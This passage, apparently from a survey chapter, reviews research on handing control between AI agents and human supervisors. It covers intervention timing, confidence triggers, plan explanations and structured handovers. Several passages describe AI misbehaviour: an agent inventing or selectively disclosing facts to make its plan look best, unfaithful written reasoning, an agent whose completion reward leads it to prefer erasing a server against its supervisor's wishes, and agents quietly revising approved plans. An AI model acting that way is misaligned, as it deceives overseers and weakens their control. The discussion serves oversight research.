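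The rule assumes that the supervisor learns of errors promptly and that her checking makes further errors less likely. Both assumptions are doubtful if she is asleep or can't tell that a claim is false. Yan and colleagues didn't test the rule on people, but they did test whether past errors help predict later ones, using 78 coding sessions held back from fitting the model and 950 runs of a benchmark of office-style tasks. Past errors improved the predictions in both. However, errors can also cluster because some sessions are harder than others. In that case, a recent error is still a reason to take over, but correcting it wouldn't prevent the next one.

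The best policy is also very sensitive to numbers that nobody has measured in practice. In simulations that started with the agent in control, people held control 46% of the time at the standard setting. Their share fell to 1% when errors were half as contagious and rose to 74% when errors were 1.5 times as contagious.

### When the supervisor may not step in

A designer who expects the supervisor to interrupt when necessary must also consider how likely she is to do so. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, call this likelihood her override propensity, p. A supervisor who is tired or trusts the machine too much has a low p.

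Suppose that leaving the agent in control would cost Δ more than having the person in control. Taking over costs her h, in attention for example, and a request from the agent costs a. There are three options:

- The agent stays in control, and the pair bear the extra cost Δ.
- The agent leaves it to her to override, which costs h and succeeds with probability p. This beats doing nothing if pΔ is greater than h.
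- The agent asks her to take over, which costs h + a and always succeeds in the model. This beats relying on her to override if (1 − p)Δ is greater than a.

Relying on the supervisor to override can be the best option only if p is at least h/(h + a). With the values Banik and Hovakimyan use, h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, this threshold is 0.6. If p is 0.7, the supervisor should override once Δ reaches 0.43, and the agent should ask her once Δ passes 0.67. If p is only 0.3, the agent shouldn't rely on her to override and should ask her once Δ passes 0.5.

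This rule assumes that both sides know the costs and want the same thing. Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating p from how often a person has overridden the agent before. But a supervisor may rarely override an agent because it rarely needs correcting, so an estimate based only on past overrides could make a careful supervisor look inattentive.

They tested the rule on a simulated drone descending to a set altitude, with a simulated person whose p they fixed in advance. The rule's average cost was 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the person stayed in control throughout and 45.6 when the agent did. These are reductions of 6% and 11%, although the paper's conclusion gives 35% and 47%. The worst result, 55.3, came from a simple rule that called in the person whenever the drone was far from its target. Such rules are easy to build, but this one made switches whose cost exceeded their benefit.

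### What should trigger a request

An agent needs some sign that its own choice is likely to be bad. Low confidence is an obvious candidate, but the many ways to measure confidence don't agree. *Effective Human-in-the-loop Control Handover via Confidence-Aware Autonomy* (Crockett, Ruvane and colleagues, 2023) compared four measures on a simulated robot dog looking for a tennis ball in a maze. The researchers cut the dog's training short so that about 8% of its choices were bad, and had it ask for help in the 15% of situations where its confidence was lowest.

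The best measure compared the robot's estimate of an action's value with its recent estimates to gauge how settled the estimate was. With this measure, the robot asked for help with 83% of its bad choices. The figure was 67% for a measure based on the gap between the two best-looking actions, and only 29% for a statistical refinement of that measure. Counting how often the robot had been in a situation before worked worst overall, because the count mostly reflected how close the robot was to its starting point.

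Even with the best measure, which would have caught most mistakes, the robot would also have asked for help with 9% of its good choices. Good choices were far more common than mistakes, so more than half of its requests would have been unnecessary.

Crockett and colleagues then had seven people supervise the robot while playing a memory game on another screen. In two minutes, the robot found an average of 24.0 balls when it sounded an alarm to ask for help, and 19.3 when the person had to notice that it was in trouble. Game scores didn't differ significantly between the two arrangements. People who kept checking on the robot did worse at the game, while those who concentrated on the game left the robot stuck for longer. A study of seven people and a toy maze is weak evidence about present-day agents, but it illustrates why handover can't depend only on a supervisor who has other work to do.

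Language models may ask clarifying questions for reasons that have little to do with uncertainty. In *Human Interventions as Labels*, Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026) gave five models short requests, such as shipping the draft addressed to Sam, together with a list of three items. When only one item fitted, four of the models still asked which one the user meant in 82–93% of cases, and the fifth did so in about 36%. The four models asked even though the researchers could read from their internal activations that the request was clear. Instructing the models not to ask needlessly increased the simulated supervisor's burden.

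These rates don't describe agents in general, because Zavattari and colleagues kept only models that sometimes asked needlessly and sometimes acted, and dropped others that always or never asked. They also used a fixed rule in place of a human supervisor, although people who checked its verdicts largely agreed with them. The study does show that asking often doesn't prove an agent is cautious. In the earlier calculation, asking about a clear request gains nothing, because the agent's choice is already as good as the supervisor's.

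### When to let the agent recover

A supervisor who sees a mistake has to guess whether the agent will fix it. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) examined 1,259 records of agents doing tasks on desktop computers and websites. They found 1,403 errors, of which the agents fixed 725 without help. Agents fixed 54.8% of errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks, but a different agent did the web tasks, so the websites may not explain the gap. Of two Claude models given the same desktop tasks, the newer recovered from 64% of its errors and the older from 44%.

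Recoveries were usually quick, with a median of two steps on desktop tasks and three on web tasks. About 27% of desktop errors were resolved within two steps. Of the rest, only around 38% were ever resolved, and some took dozens of steps. A supervisor can therefore learn from how long an error lasts, just as the agent waiting at night could learn from silence. It makes sense for the supervisor to wait two or three steps before stepping in, unless the agent's next action can't be undone.

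Agents did no better when they resolved some of their errors than when they resolved none, completing 18% and 21% of tasks respectively. They completed 60% when they resolved every error, but those tasks may have been easier, so recovery may not have caused the higher completion rate.

Duan and colleagues also built a program that uses an agent's last few steps to predict whether it will recover. The program caught 59% to 75% of the errors the agents never resolved, depending on the model. About 30% of its warnings were about errors the agents went on to fix. Nobody acted on the warnings, so the study doesn't show whether intervening would have helped.

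Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, measured the effect of intervening. Their agents handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock for a simulated online shop. Other language models acted as supervisors and saw each irreversible action before it happened. A supervisor could let the action go ahead or, once per run, replace it with another, but it wasn't told whether the run would fail.

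To score an intervention, Canale and Soulis restored the shop to its state just before the action the supervisor replaced. They let the agent continue five times from the supervisor's action and five times from its original one. The score is the success rate with the supervisor's action minus the rate with the original, less 5 points for interrupting. A supervisor that misses a failure scores zero on that run, and one that turns a likely success into a failure gets a negative score. In a related test, where models diagnosed failed runs afterwards, one model changed the amount of a refund and reduced the agent's success from three runs in five to none.

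Five supervisor models monitored 62 runs that were heading for failure and 25 that were heading for success. They stepped in on nearly all the failing runs, but raised the success rate on those runs by only 31 to 46 points. Recognizing that something was wrong was therefore much easier than choosing when and how to correct it. GPT-6.1 Sol raised success by 45 points when it diagnosed the failures afterwards, but by only 31 points when it intervened during the run. It tended to step in early and make the agent read a document, so the agent could still make the same mistake later.

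Needless interventions did no measurable harm in this shop, because the agent usually finished the job anyway. Each supervisor made between one and eight of them in the 25 successful runs. Needless interventions would matter more in ordinary use, where failures are rarer. If one run in ten were heading for failure, about three quarters of the interventions by GPT-6 Luna, the supervisor most prone to interrupt, would be needless. Canale and Soulis also replayed the failed runs and kept only the failures from which the agent almost never recovered. Their results therefore leave out errors that the agent might have corrected itself, where Duan and colleagues would have the supervisor wait. No human supervisors took part.

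### What users of a coding agent do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), a study of how people use its coding agent, Claude Code, provides the largest body of evidence on real supervisors. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action by default, but users could turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around ten sessions.

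These two percentages have different units. A session is a whole working conversation, and a turn is one stretch of work by the agent between the user's messages, with a median length of about 45 seconds. Experienced users interrupt in 9% of turns, which could mean a much larger share of sessions. If a session had ten turns and interruptions were independent, a rate of 5% per turn would mean at least one interruption in 40% of sessions, and a rate of 9% would mean at least one in 61%.

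Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action beforehand and so have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something looks wrong. This is plausible, but the comparison is between people with different amounts of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start. Some may also have only then changed the default setting. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an automated check is now replacing approval of each action as the default on most plans, so a session without manual approval no longer shows that the user chose to trust the agent.

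The agent also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it asked more often than people interrupted. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the person had enough help to continue alone. People therefore often interrupt to pass on private information or to take over as planned, so an interruption doesn't always mean that the agent made a mistake.

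None of this shows whether the interruptions were right. Anthropic's records show what happened after a person stepped in, but not what would have happened otherwise, so a user who interrupts two steps before the agent would have corrected itself looks the same as one who prevents a disaster. The records are even less informative about when someone should have interrupted and didn't. Claude classified the reasons for stopping, and the researchers couldn't check its classifications because privacy rules barred them from reading the conversations. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions. To find out, researchers would have to replay real sessions with and without the intervention, as Canale and Soulis did in their simulated shop, or randomly vary when the agent asks.

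## Agreeing on a plan when agent and supervisor understand the task differently

Anthropic found that people who interrupt a coding agent most often do so to supply missing context or a correction. Supplying it before the work starts usually takes less work, because changing course then means editing a list of steps instead of undoing them. But a supervisor and an agent who understand the task differently may also judge the same plan differently. In the database move, the supervisor thinks the last backup worked, so a three-hour pause looks like a blunder to her, while the agent calculates that letting the job run, as she prefers, would be just as bad.

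### What the plan has to contain

Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus gave the classic account of joint planning in *Collaborative Plans for Complex Group Action* (1996). Roughly, parties have what they call a SharedPlan when they agree on a goal and on a recipe, meaning the steps that achieve it. For each step, someone is able to do it and intends to, and the others believe this. A plan with gaps counts as a partial SharedPlan if the parties also intend to fill the gaps.

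Nobody has to know how the others will do their steps, so the supervisor needn't learn the order in which the agent copies the tables. But Grosz and Kraus require each party to intend that the others succeed, as well as to do its own part. A party shouldn't take on anything that makes someone else's step impossible, and it has a reason to tell the others when it can't do its own step. If the supervisor had listed "open the customer records for the auditors at eight" as one of her steps, the agent could have worked out that a three-hour pause conflicts with it.

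Software that merely connects agents and tools doesn't fill this gap. As Mirsky and colleagues point out, a shared protocol doesn't establish who is responsible for a subtask, or how the plan should change when someone can't do their part. The two sides need to write these things down. Once both know about the failed backup and the audit, their plan for the database might look like this:

- Goal: open the customer records on the new server by eight, and keep at least two copies of them.
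- Steps: finish copying at seven, switch the applications over, leave the old server running, make a backup once the auditors have gone, and then erase the old server.
- Who does what: the agent does the technical work, and the supervisor tells it when the auditors have gone and approves the erasure.
- Assumptions: the copying ends by seven, and the old server keeps working.
- Reasons to reopen the plan: the copying falls half an hour behind, the old server reports disk errors, or someone moves the audit.

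Without the last two entries, the agent might keep following the plan after the facts behind it had changed.

### Showing the reasons and the expected result

A supervisor who reads such a list knows what the agent intends to do, but not why, or how well it is likely to go. *Humans and Autonomy* (Barnes, Chen and Hill, 2017) describes a model from the US Army Research Laboratory of what an agent should show her. The model has three levels, which draw on Endsley's account of situation awareness. The first covers the agent's actions and plans, the second its reasoning, and the third the outcomes it predicts.

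One experiment simulated the defence of a military base with unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles. In each of 24 scenarios, the agent recommended one of two plans. Participants also received alerts, which supported the agent's choice in 63% of scenarios and the alternative in the rest, so accepting every recommendation was a poor policy. When the display included the agent's reasons, people accepted fewer bad recommendations and also rejected fewer good ones. Performance improved again when the display also included predicted outcomes. The extra information neither slowed people down nor increased their workload.

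In that experiment, the predictions came with information about how uncertain they were. A second experiment separated the predictions from the uncertainty information and found that showing uncertainty improved decisions, most clearly by helping people reject the agent's choice when the alternative was better. It did not significantly raise their trust. In simulations of a small robot accompanying an infantry squad, reasons and predictions both increased trust, but showing uncertainty did not increase it further. Barnes and Chen, who helped develop the model and its tests, accept that the case for displaying uncertainty is unsettled.

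In a simulated convoy, short explanations of the agent's reasoning made people less likely to over-rely on it, but unnecessary information hurt their performance. The database agent has taken several hundred steps, so it needs some way to choose which of its reasons to give.

### Explaining only what the supervisor needs to know

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, propose that an agent choose its explanation by comparing its own model of the task with the listener's. Earlier planning systems mostly justified a plan by their own model, which the paper calls a soliloquy. In model reconciliation, the agent instead corrects only the differences between the two models that affect the listener's view of the plan.

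A model M consists of the current state, the goal and the available actions, with the requirements, effects and cost of each. Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, which is infinite if π doesn't reach the goal. Let C\*(M) be the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The agent has its own model, M_A, and a model of what the supervisor believes, M_S. Its plan π\* is the cheapest in M_A. The plan needs explaining if

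C(π\*, M_S) > C\*(M_S),

which means that the supervisor can see a better one. An explanation E is a set of corrections, each changing one item in M_S to match M_A. The explanation is complete if

C(π\*, M_S + E) = C\*(M_S + E),

so that the agent's plan is also the best one in the corrected model. The agent looks for the smallest complete set. It isn't enough to show that the plan would work, because the supervisor could agree and still prefer another.

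In the database example, suppose that each hour without customer records costs 1, or 11 during the audit. Erasing the old server without a backup costs 20, and running it for an extra day costs 5. The table shows the cost of three plans under models that include different facts.

| Plan | Neither fact | Failed backup only | Audit only | Both facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy until seven, then erase the old server | 4 | 24 | 4 | 24 |
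| Pause for a backup and finish at ten | 7 | 7 | 27 | 27 |
| Copy until seven, keep the old server, back up later | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The agent knows that the last backup failed, so it plans to pause, at a cost of 7. Nobody has told it about an audit, so its model of what the supervisor knows includes neither fact. In that model, carrying on until seven costs only 4, and pausing looks wrong. Adding the one fact that the last backup failed raises the cost of carrying on to 24 and makes pausing the best plan. The agent's explanation can therefore leave out its retries, its workarounds and everything else she hasn't seen.

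A method like this leaves out more in some tasks than in others. Chakraborti and colleagues randomly removed parts of a planner's model to create a simulated human's model. In block-stacking problems with ten differences between the models, the smallest complete explanation contained two or three corrections. In delivery problems with five differences, it contained four or five. Finding this explanation can be slow. On one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

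The smallest explanation can also stop justifying the plan if the person later learns more about the task. In the paper's example, a robot must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, and its tucking action does both. A person who knows none of this wonders why it tucks. Telling her that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to justify the plan. If she later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, she will think the robot has forgotten a step. The robot could have avoided this by telling her that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers it. Chakraborti and colleagues call such an explanation monotonic, because no further correction can invalidate it. In the block-stacking problems, monotonic explanations needed three to five corrections.

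Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on people in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, a follow-up with the same main title. They asked 22 participants to explain a rescue robot's routes to a teammate with an outdated map. With no limit on how much information they could give, most participants marked every difference between the maps. When told to give as little as possible, most gave the smallest set of differences that completely explained the route. Participants were more confident that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient, and some added comparisons with the cost of other routes.

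Another 27 people played the teammate and judged the robot's routes. Those who asked for an explanation overwhelmingly drew the right conclusion about the route. However, every correction they saw was true, so the study doesn't show whether people would notice a false one.

An agent can also avoid explaining itself by choosing a plan its supervisor expects. In the second study, the robot's best routes had an average cost of 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections to explain. The routes that looked best on the human's map needed no corrections but had a cost of 16, and compromise routes had a cost of 8.5 and needed one correction. For the database agent, the expected plan would be to erase the old server at seven without a backup.

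### When the agent's picture is the wrong one

The supervisor does know about the audit, so the agent has guessed her model incorrectly. When it reports the failed backup, she has both facts, and the pause costs 27 in her model, more than either alternative. The explanation therefore does not justify the agent's plan. It is still useful, because she can now see that her own plan would cost 24 and that keeping the old server is much better than either plan.

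The supervisor must then send back a correction, such as "the auditors need the records at eight." The agent's model now includes both facts, as hers does, and the agent arrives at the same plan. If she only replied "no, don't pause," the agent's model would still lack the audit, and the agent might comply by erasing the old server at seven.

Chakraborti and colleagues mention that a person might respond by asking for a change to the robot's model, but their 2017 algorithm changes only the human's model, and always towards the robot's. It can therefore correct a belief that is true. Suppose the agent learned that the supervisor believed there was an audit but did not add the audit to its own model. The smallest explanation that justified the pause would then consist of two corrections, that the backup failed and that there is no audit. An agent that finds an unfamiliar belief in its supervisor's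 model should therefore ask about it before treating it as a mistake.

The method also takes the supervisor's model as given, as *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) still notes. In practice the agent has to infer what she believes from what she has said and seen. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) adds that the method assumes a perfectly rational human, but reports that the explanations often help anyway. A supervisor woken at three might understand that the backup failed without working out what will happen at seven. The agent should then state the consequence too, which the third level of the Army's transparency model covers.

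Another approach lets the supervisor ask about alternatives. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) turns a person's question about why the plan doesn't do something else into an extra constraint on the planning problem. The planner needs no model of the supervisor's beliefs, but the method works only if she thinks to ask. If she asks why the records can't be open by eight, the agent can add that deadline and plan again. Because the agent's model includes the failed backup, the lowest-cost plan that meets the deadline is to keep the old server, at a cost of 9 instead of 7. The agent can then tell her that the deadline adds 2 to the plan's cost, even if she never mentions an audit.

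A false correction can also persuade. Chakraborti and colleagues require every correction to match the agent's own model, and warn that a planner could otherwise give explanations it knows to be false. In the database example, the agent could make the pause look best by inventing any problem that added more than 3 to the cost of carrying on in the presumed model. Mirsky and colleagues note that selective disclosure can change someone's decision even if every disclosed fact is true. For example, an agent might report the failed backup but omit that the old server could stay on.

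A language model's written explanation may also leave out factors that influenced the plan. Feng and colleagues likewise note that the value of interfaces that display an agent's reasoning depends on how faithful that reasoning is. A supervisor therefore can't judge an explanation by how sensible it sounds. She can instead open the backup log and check the one fact on which the case for a pause depends.

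### Plan-first interfaces

Some tools for working with language-model agents now show the user a plan before the agent acts. In GitHub Copilot and Gemini Deep Research, the user reviews the plan and asks for changes in conversation, according to *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026). Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, and Cocoa, an academic prototype, let users add, edit and remove steps themselves. Cocoa also lets them take over individual steps. Coding tools such as Claude Code have a plan mode, in which the agent can read files but not change them until the user accepts its plan.

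These interfaces give a supervisor a natural place to mention an audit, but people may not improve the plans they are shown. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied this with 248 people, who each supervised an agent through six simulated tasks, such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a weak model by current standards. The agent's initial plan was good in three tasks and flawed in the other three. The researchers varied whether people could edit the plan and whether they could check and correct each action as the agent carried it out. The table shows the share of tasks that ended with a correct result.

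| | Agent acts alone | Person checks each action |
|---|---|---|
| Person can't edit the plan | 54% | 53% |
| Person can edit the plan | 47% | 56% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the averages combine opposite effects on different tasks. In the currency task, the agent's plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could perform only one action per step, so it failed every time when nobody could edit the plan. Editing raised the success rate only to 10–13%, because most people didn't split the step. Editing also made good plans worse. Plans that had scored 5 out of 5 averaged 4.3 to 4.8 after editing, and in the alarm task this significantly reduced the success rate.

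People mostly trusted the plans, good or bad. In the currency task, 80–89% of those who couldn't edit the plan trusted it to produce the right outcome. The researchers suggest that the plans' clear, logical layout made them look sound. Overall, by their measure, people's trust was correctly placed only half the time, and being able to edit the plans made no difference.

That figure probably overstates how often people misplaced their trust. The researchers counted trust in any imperfect plan as a mistake, even if the plan worked. In a credit card task, 79% of the people who could neither edit nor check trusted the flawed plan, and the agent got the right result for 78% of them. The currency task is better evidence of misplaced trust, because that plan always failed.

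The participants in *Plan-Then-Execute* also differed from the supervisor in the database example because they had no private information to add. The task description contained everything they needed, so they were only checking the agent's plan for mistakes. The study shows that people are unreliable at finding flaws in a plausible plan. It doesn't test whether seeing a plan prompts them to contribute information the agent couldn't have known, which is the better reason for showing it to them.

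He, Kim and colleagues gave people more ways to change a plan. Their prototype shows the plan as a diagram of steps assigned to different agents, and 13 employees of an industry laboratory used it to repair faulty plans. Participants could edit steps by hand or ask the planner to rewrite the whole plan. One version also let them ask for a rewrite of a selected part, or merge and split steps automatically. The extra tools reduced effort, but people produced slightly better plans without them. Ten of the 13 reviewed the plan carefully before running anything, while three ran it early and used the failures to decide what to edit. Participants checked less as the session went on, a problem that also affects approval prompts.

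Participants sent the planner 178 written messages. In 169 of them they told it what to change, and in only nine they described what was wrong. An instruction is quick to carry out, but it leaves out why the change is needed. An agent told to "finish by eight" will meet the deadline, but one that knows about the audit can also avoid restarting the new server at nine.

A planner can fail to repair a plan correctly if it sees too little of it. He, Kim and colleagues tested this with arithmetic problems whose plans they had deliberately broken. The repaired plan gave the right answer 84% of the time when the language model rewrote the whole plan, 55% when it saw and rewrote only the faulty part, and 66% when it saw the whole plan but rewrote only the faulty part. However, whole-plan rewrites sometimes altered steps that nobody had asked to change, so the supervisor would have to read the plan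 again to be sure what she was approving.

### When execution departs from the approved plan

An agent with a good plan can still fail to carry it out correctly. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, the agent had a top-rated plan in 717 cases and still produced the wrong result in 235 of them. In about half of these failures, it chose the right actions but got a detail wrong, such as a date or an amount. In nearly all the rest, it couldn't turn a step into a valid action. The trip task probably accounts for most of the failures, because the agent tended to pick an itinerary that didn't match the request. When people checked each action, the success rate on that task rose from about 5% to about 23%, so most of them still missed the error.

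Newer models presumably make fewer such mistakes, but a short step in a plan can still stand for many actions. "Switch the applications over" might involve dozens of commands, any of which could be wrong. He, Demartini and Gadiraju suggest showing the predicted action next to each step during planning so that people can see what they are agreeing to.

The study's participants couldn't change the plan once execution had begun, so someone who noticed that the agent had skipped the second currency transaction couldn't add a step for it. In the diagram-based prototype, people could run a single step, look at its output and then edit the rest of the plan, which would let them add a missing step like this one.

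When the agent departs from the plan, its response should depend on which part of the plan no longer holds. If it copies one table by a different method with the same result, it can mention this in its next report. But suppose the copying slows down and the agent now expects to finish at half past eight. The supervisor approved a plan that would end at seven, so the agent can't assume her approval covers the new one. It should tell her at once, because the delay threatens her appointment with the auditors. Meanwhile, it can keep copying, which is useful under any plan, and hold off on the steps that depended on finishing by seven.

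Many agents would instead revise the plan themselves and carry on. That may be sensible for a small repair, but it leaves the supervisor relying on a plan the agent no longer follows. Mirsky and colleagues recommend that the software record responsibilities and outstanding commitments alongside the state of the work. When a step fails, the agent can then consult whoever depends on that step, rather than just calling the language model again as other systems would.

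### Disagreements that survive the exchange

The agent and supervisor may exchange everything they know and still disagree. Mirsky and colleagues prescribe inquiry, deliberation and negotiation as remedies. These differ in what counts as progress and in when the conversation should end.

If the supervisor doubts that the backup failed, the two sides need to find out whether it can be restored, by testing it, before they discuss plans. If they accept the same facts and want the same things but favour different plans, they should compare the plans against their shared goal, as in the cost table. They can stop when one plan proves better or when the person with authority chooses.

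Sharing information will not settle a conflict of interests. Suppose the company's security team wants the old server erased tonight because it has a known weakness, while the supervisor wants to keep it until there is a backup. Both can accept every fact about the audit and the failed backup and still disagree, because they weigh the risks differently. They could compromise, for example by disconnecting the old server from the network until the backup exists.

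Conflict can also arise with an agent whose training rewarded it for finishing jobs. Suppose it adds a penalty of 20 for any job left unfinished in the morning. With both facts in its model, keeping the old server now has a total penalty of 29, and the plan with the lowest total is to erase it at seven, at 24. Telling the agent more about the audit won't change this. The supervisor doesn't need to bargain with it, since she has the authority to forbid the erasure, but she does need to recognize that they disagree about goals rather than facts. A useful sign is that the agent still ranks the plans differently once it has every relevant fact.

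Some systems handle disagreement by having several language models debate for a fixed number of rounds, after which a vote or another model picks the winner. Mirsky and colleagues object that this yields an answer without showing which evidence supports it, and that the debate stops after a set number of rounds regardless of whether the dispute is resolved. They favour dialogue protocols from argumentation research, which specify what each side may say, what its statements commit it to, and when the exchange ends. Language models can help by extracting the arguments from ordinary text, but a formal protocol's guarantees hold only if the extraction is accurate and complete.

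Mirsky and colleagues also warn that merging several people's positions into one recommendation can hide whose priorities prevailed. If the supervisor overrules the security team, the agent's plan should record that the team wanted the server erased and that she decided to keep it.

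## Reporting unfinished work and reconciling conflicting accounts

A person or agent who takes over a task partway through needs to know what has happened so far, as well as what was planned. They often have to learn what has happened from a report by the side that is leaving. In 1995 a hospital in Tampa amputated the wrong leg of a patient named Willie King. *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (Patterson, Roth and colleagues, 2004) traces this partly to a handover between two nurses, in which the first nurse did not mention that a clerk had entered the wrong leg for amputation.

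### What a successor needs from a report

According to Patterson and colleagues, a poor handover can leave the successor with a wrong picture of the current state, or unprepared for the effects of an important event they missed. It can also lead them to drop work in progress, do it twice, or change the plan without good reason. A report therefore has to cover the current state, what it means for the goal, what is still outstanding, and what to do if things change.

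Many hospitals use a format called I-PASS for this when one shift of doctors takes over from another. The letters stand for the five elements in the table. The last column applies them to the database move, assuming the agent hands over at seven so the supervisor can switch the applications across by hand.

| Element | In a hospital | In the database move |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | Needs action before the audit at eight |
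| Patient summary | What brought the patient in, what has happened since and the current plan | All tables are on the new server, the applications still use the old one, and the last backup failed |
| Action list | What the next doctor has to do | Switch the applications over, make a backup after the audit, then erase the old server |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What might happen, and what to do if it does | If the applications can't connect to the new server by 7:45, keep them on the old one |
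| Synthesis by receiver | The next doctor sums up what they have heard | The supervisor sums up the report and asks questions |

An agent's action list should also separate the steps it hasn't started from those it has started but not confirmed. Suppose the agent has sent the command to switch the applications and received no reply. A successor who assumes the command worked may leave the applications on the old server, and one who assumes it failed may send it again.

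### How people hand over high-risk work

Patterson and colleagues went back to observers' notes from NASA's space shuttle mission control, two Canadian nuclear power plants, an American railway dispatch centre and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. They looked for 21 handover strategies and found 19 of them in at least one setting. In all four settings, people handed over by talking face to face, and the incoming person asked questions. The conversation typically took one to fifteen minutes.

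The incoming person usually also checked the displays and read recent log entries, so the conversation could cover things the displays didn't show. Ambulance dispatchers, for example, didn't normally tell each other where the ambulances were, because a map showed them. They did so when the map was wrong, and they also mentioned problems it couldn't show, such as a broken stretcher.

Shuttle controllers also passed on their views about decisions that others might reopen. One outgoing controller told his successor he thought a power unit with a hydraulic leak should be off during re-entry, so the successor could make the same case if the question came up again. The database agent could likewise record why it and the supervisor decided against pausing for a backup, so that a successor with only some of the facts doesn't return to the idea of pausing.

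A handover is also a chance to find mistakes, because the newcomer hasn't spent hours working from the same assumptions. In 16 shuttle handovers, eight of the 75 questions people asked were attempts to catch errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?" Shuttle shifts overlapped by an hour, so the outgoing controller could watch the successor work and correct misunderstandings.

Patterson and colleagues thought automatic logs could supplement these conversations but not replace them, because the logs of the time didn't pick out significant changes, unexpected events or urgent priorities. A language model can now attempt that selection. The researchers described what careful organizations did, but didn't test whether any of the 21 strategies worked.

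### What structured reports changed in hospitals

Amy Starmer and colleagues tested the I-PASS handover programme on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada (*Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, 2014). They counted errors across 10,740 admissions, for six months before the programme and six months after it, at the same time of year. Per 100 admissions, medical errors fell 23%, from 24.5 to 18.8, and cases of preventable harm to patients fell 30%, from 4.7 to 3.3. Handovers took about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods.

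The study had no comparison group, so something else that changed at these hospitals could have reduced the errors. Two details make this less likely. Harm that doctors couldn't have prevented stayed at about 3 cases per 100 admissions, and the physicians who classified the incidents didn't know which period each one came from, although the nurses who collected them did. Handovers improved at all nine hospitals, but error rates fell significantly at only six. By a rough calculation from each hospital's figures, about two thirds of the overall reduction came from the two hospitals that started with the highest error rates, both above 50 per 100 admissions, and unusually high rates often fall without any intervention.

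Later studies consistently found that training changes what people report, but their findings on harm are less consistent. *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and colleagues, 2023) followed 32 hospitals that treated adults, children or both. The share of spoken handovers that usually or always included all five elements rose from 20% to 66%, and doctors reported 47% fewer cases of harm from bad handovers. However, the doctors reported harm from memory and knew about the programme, and several of the researchers own shares in a company that sells I-PASS training. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) followed surgical teams for 18 months. The teams kept to the format, but readmission rates did not change significantly.

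*Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward* (Tam, Nijjar and colleagues, 2018), a randomized trial of a similar programme, found no reduction in errors. Nine ward teams at a Vancouver hospital received 45 minutes of training and nine carried on as before. The trained teams handed over about a third more patients. Reviewers found errors in the care of 4.8% of the patients handed over by trained teams and 4.1% of those handed over by the others. Because there were only 20 errors in all, the results are compatible with anything from half as many errors after training to nearly three times as many, so they don't contradict the 2014 result.

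Besides the form, I-PASS gave doctors a two-hour workshop, role-play practice and feedback from senior staff who watched their handovers. Nobody can tell from the 2014 study which of these parts mattered. Instructing a software agent to use the five headings copies only the easiest part of the programme and leaves out the training and feedback.

### Reading information back

In a read-back, the receiver repeats what they heard so that the sender can correct it. Patterson and colleagues saw no read-back during handovers in any of their four settings. I-PASS includes one, as a summary by the receiver. In the 32-hospital study, the share of spoken handovers with a very good or excellent summary rose from 31% to 83%. The hospitals introduced the summary together with the rest of I-PASS, so these studies don't show how many errors it prevents on its own.

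A summary in the receiver's own words reveals more than repetition does. Suppose the database agent reports that the backup failed and that it will leave the old server running. The supervisor can show that she heard by replying, "The backup failed and you're leaving the old server on." If she instead replies, "So we'll have no proper backup while the auditors are working," she also shows that she understands the consequence, and she tells the agent about the audit.

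The same check helps when control goes back to the agent. Before its first action, the agent can list what it believes changed while the supervisor was in charge. If the list leaves out the table she renamed, she can add it before a command fails. The agent may still use the old name even if the list is correct, so she should check its first few commands.

Read-back confirms that a message was received correctly, but it doesn't catch errors in the original message. The clerk's entry for Willie King listed the wrong leg, so a nurse who read it back accurately would have repeated the mistake.

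### Comparing the report with the log

Checking whether a report is true requires a second source. Where software records the work, that source can be telemetry, the automatic, time-stamped record of what a system did and measured. In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) built a program that compares telemetry with the outgoing worker's report and tracks where each fact came from (its provenance). Model reconciliation starts from what the listener believes, but this program compares two accounts of the task itself, because when the report is written, nobody may know who the successor will be. The program works in five steps.

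1. It extracts facts of a few fixed types, such as where somebody is or what they need. Simple rules are enough for the log. For the worker's report, a language model first rewrites the text as short standard sentences.
2. It aligns the two sets of facts by matching names. A language model works out whom a phrase such as "someone to the north" refers to.
3. It labels each fact as corroborated, found in only one source, or conflicting. Two facts conflict only if they can't both be true, as when they place one person in two rooms. The program keeps both and marks the conflict.
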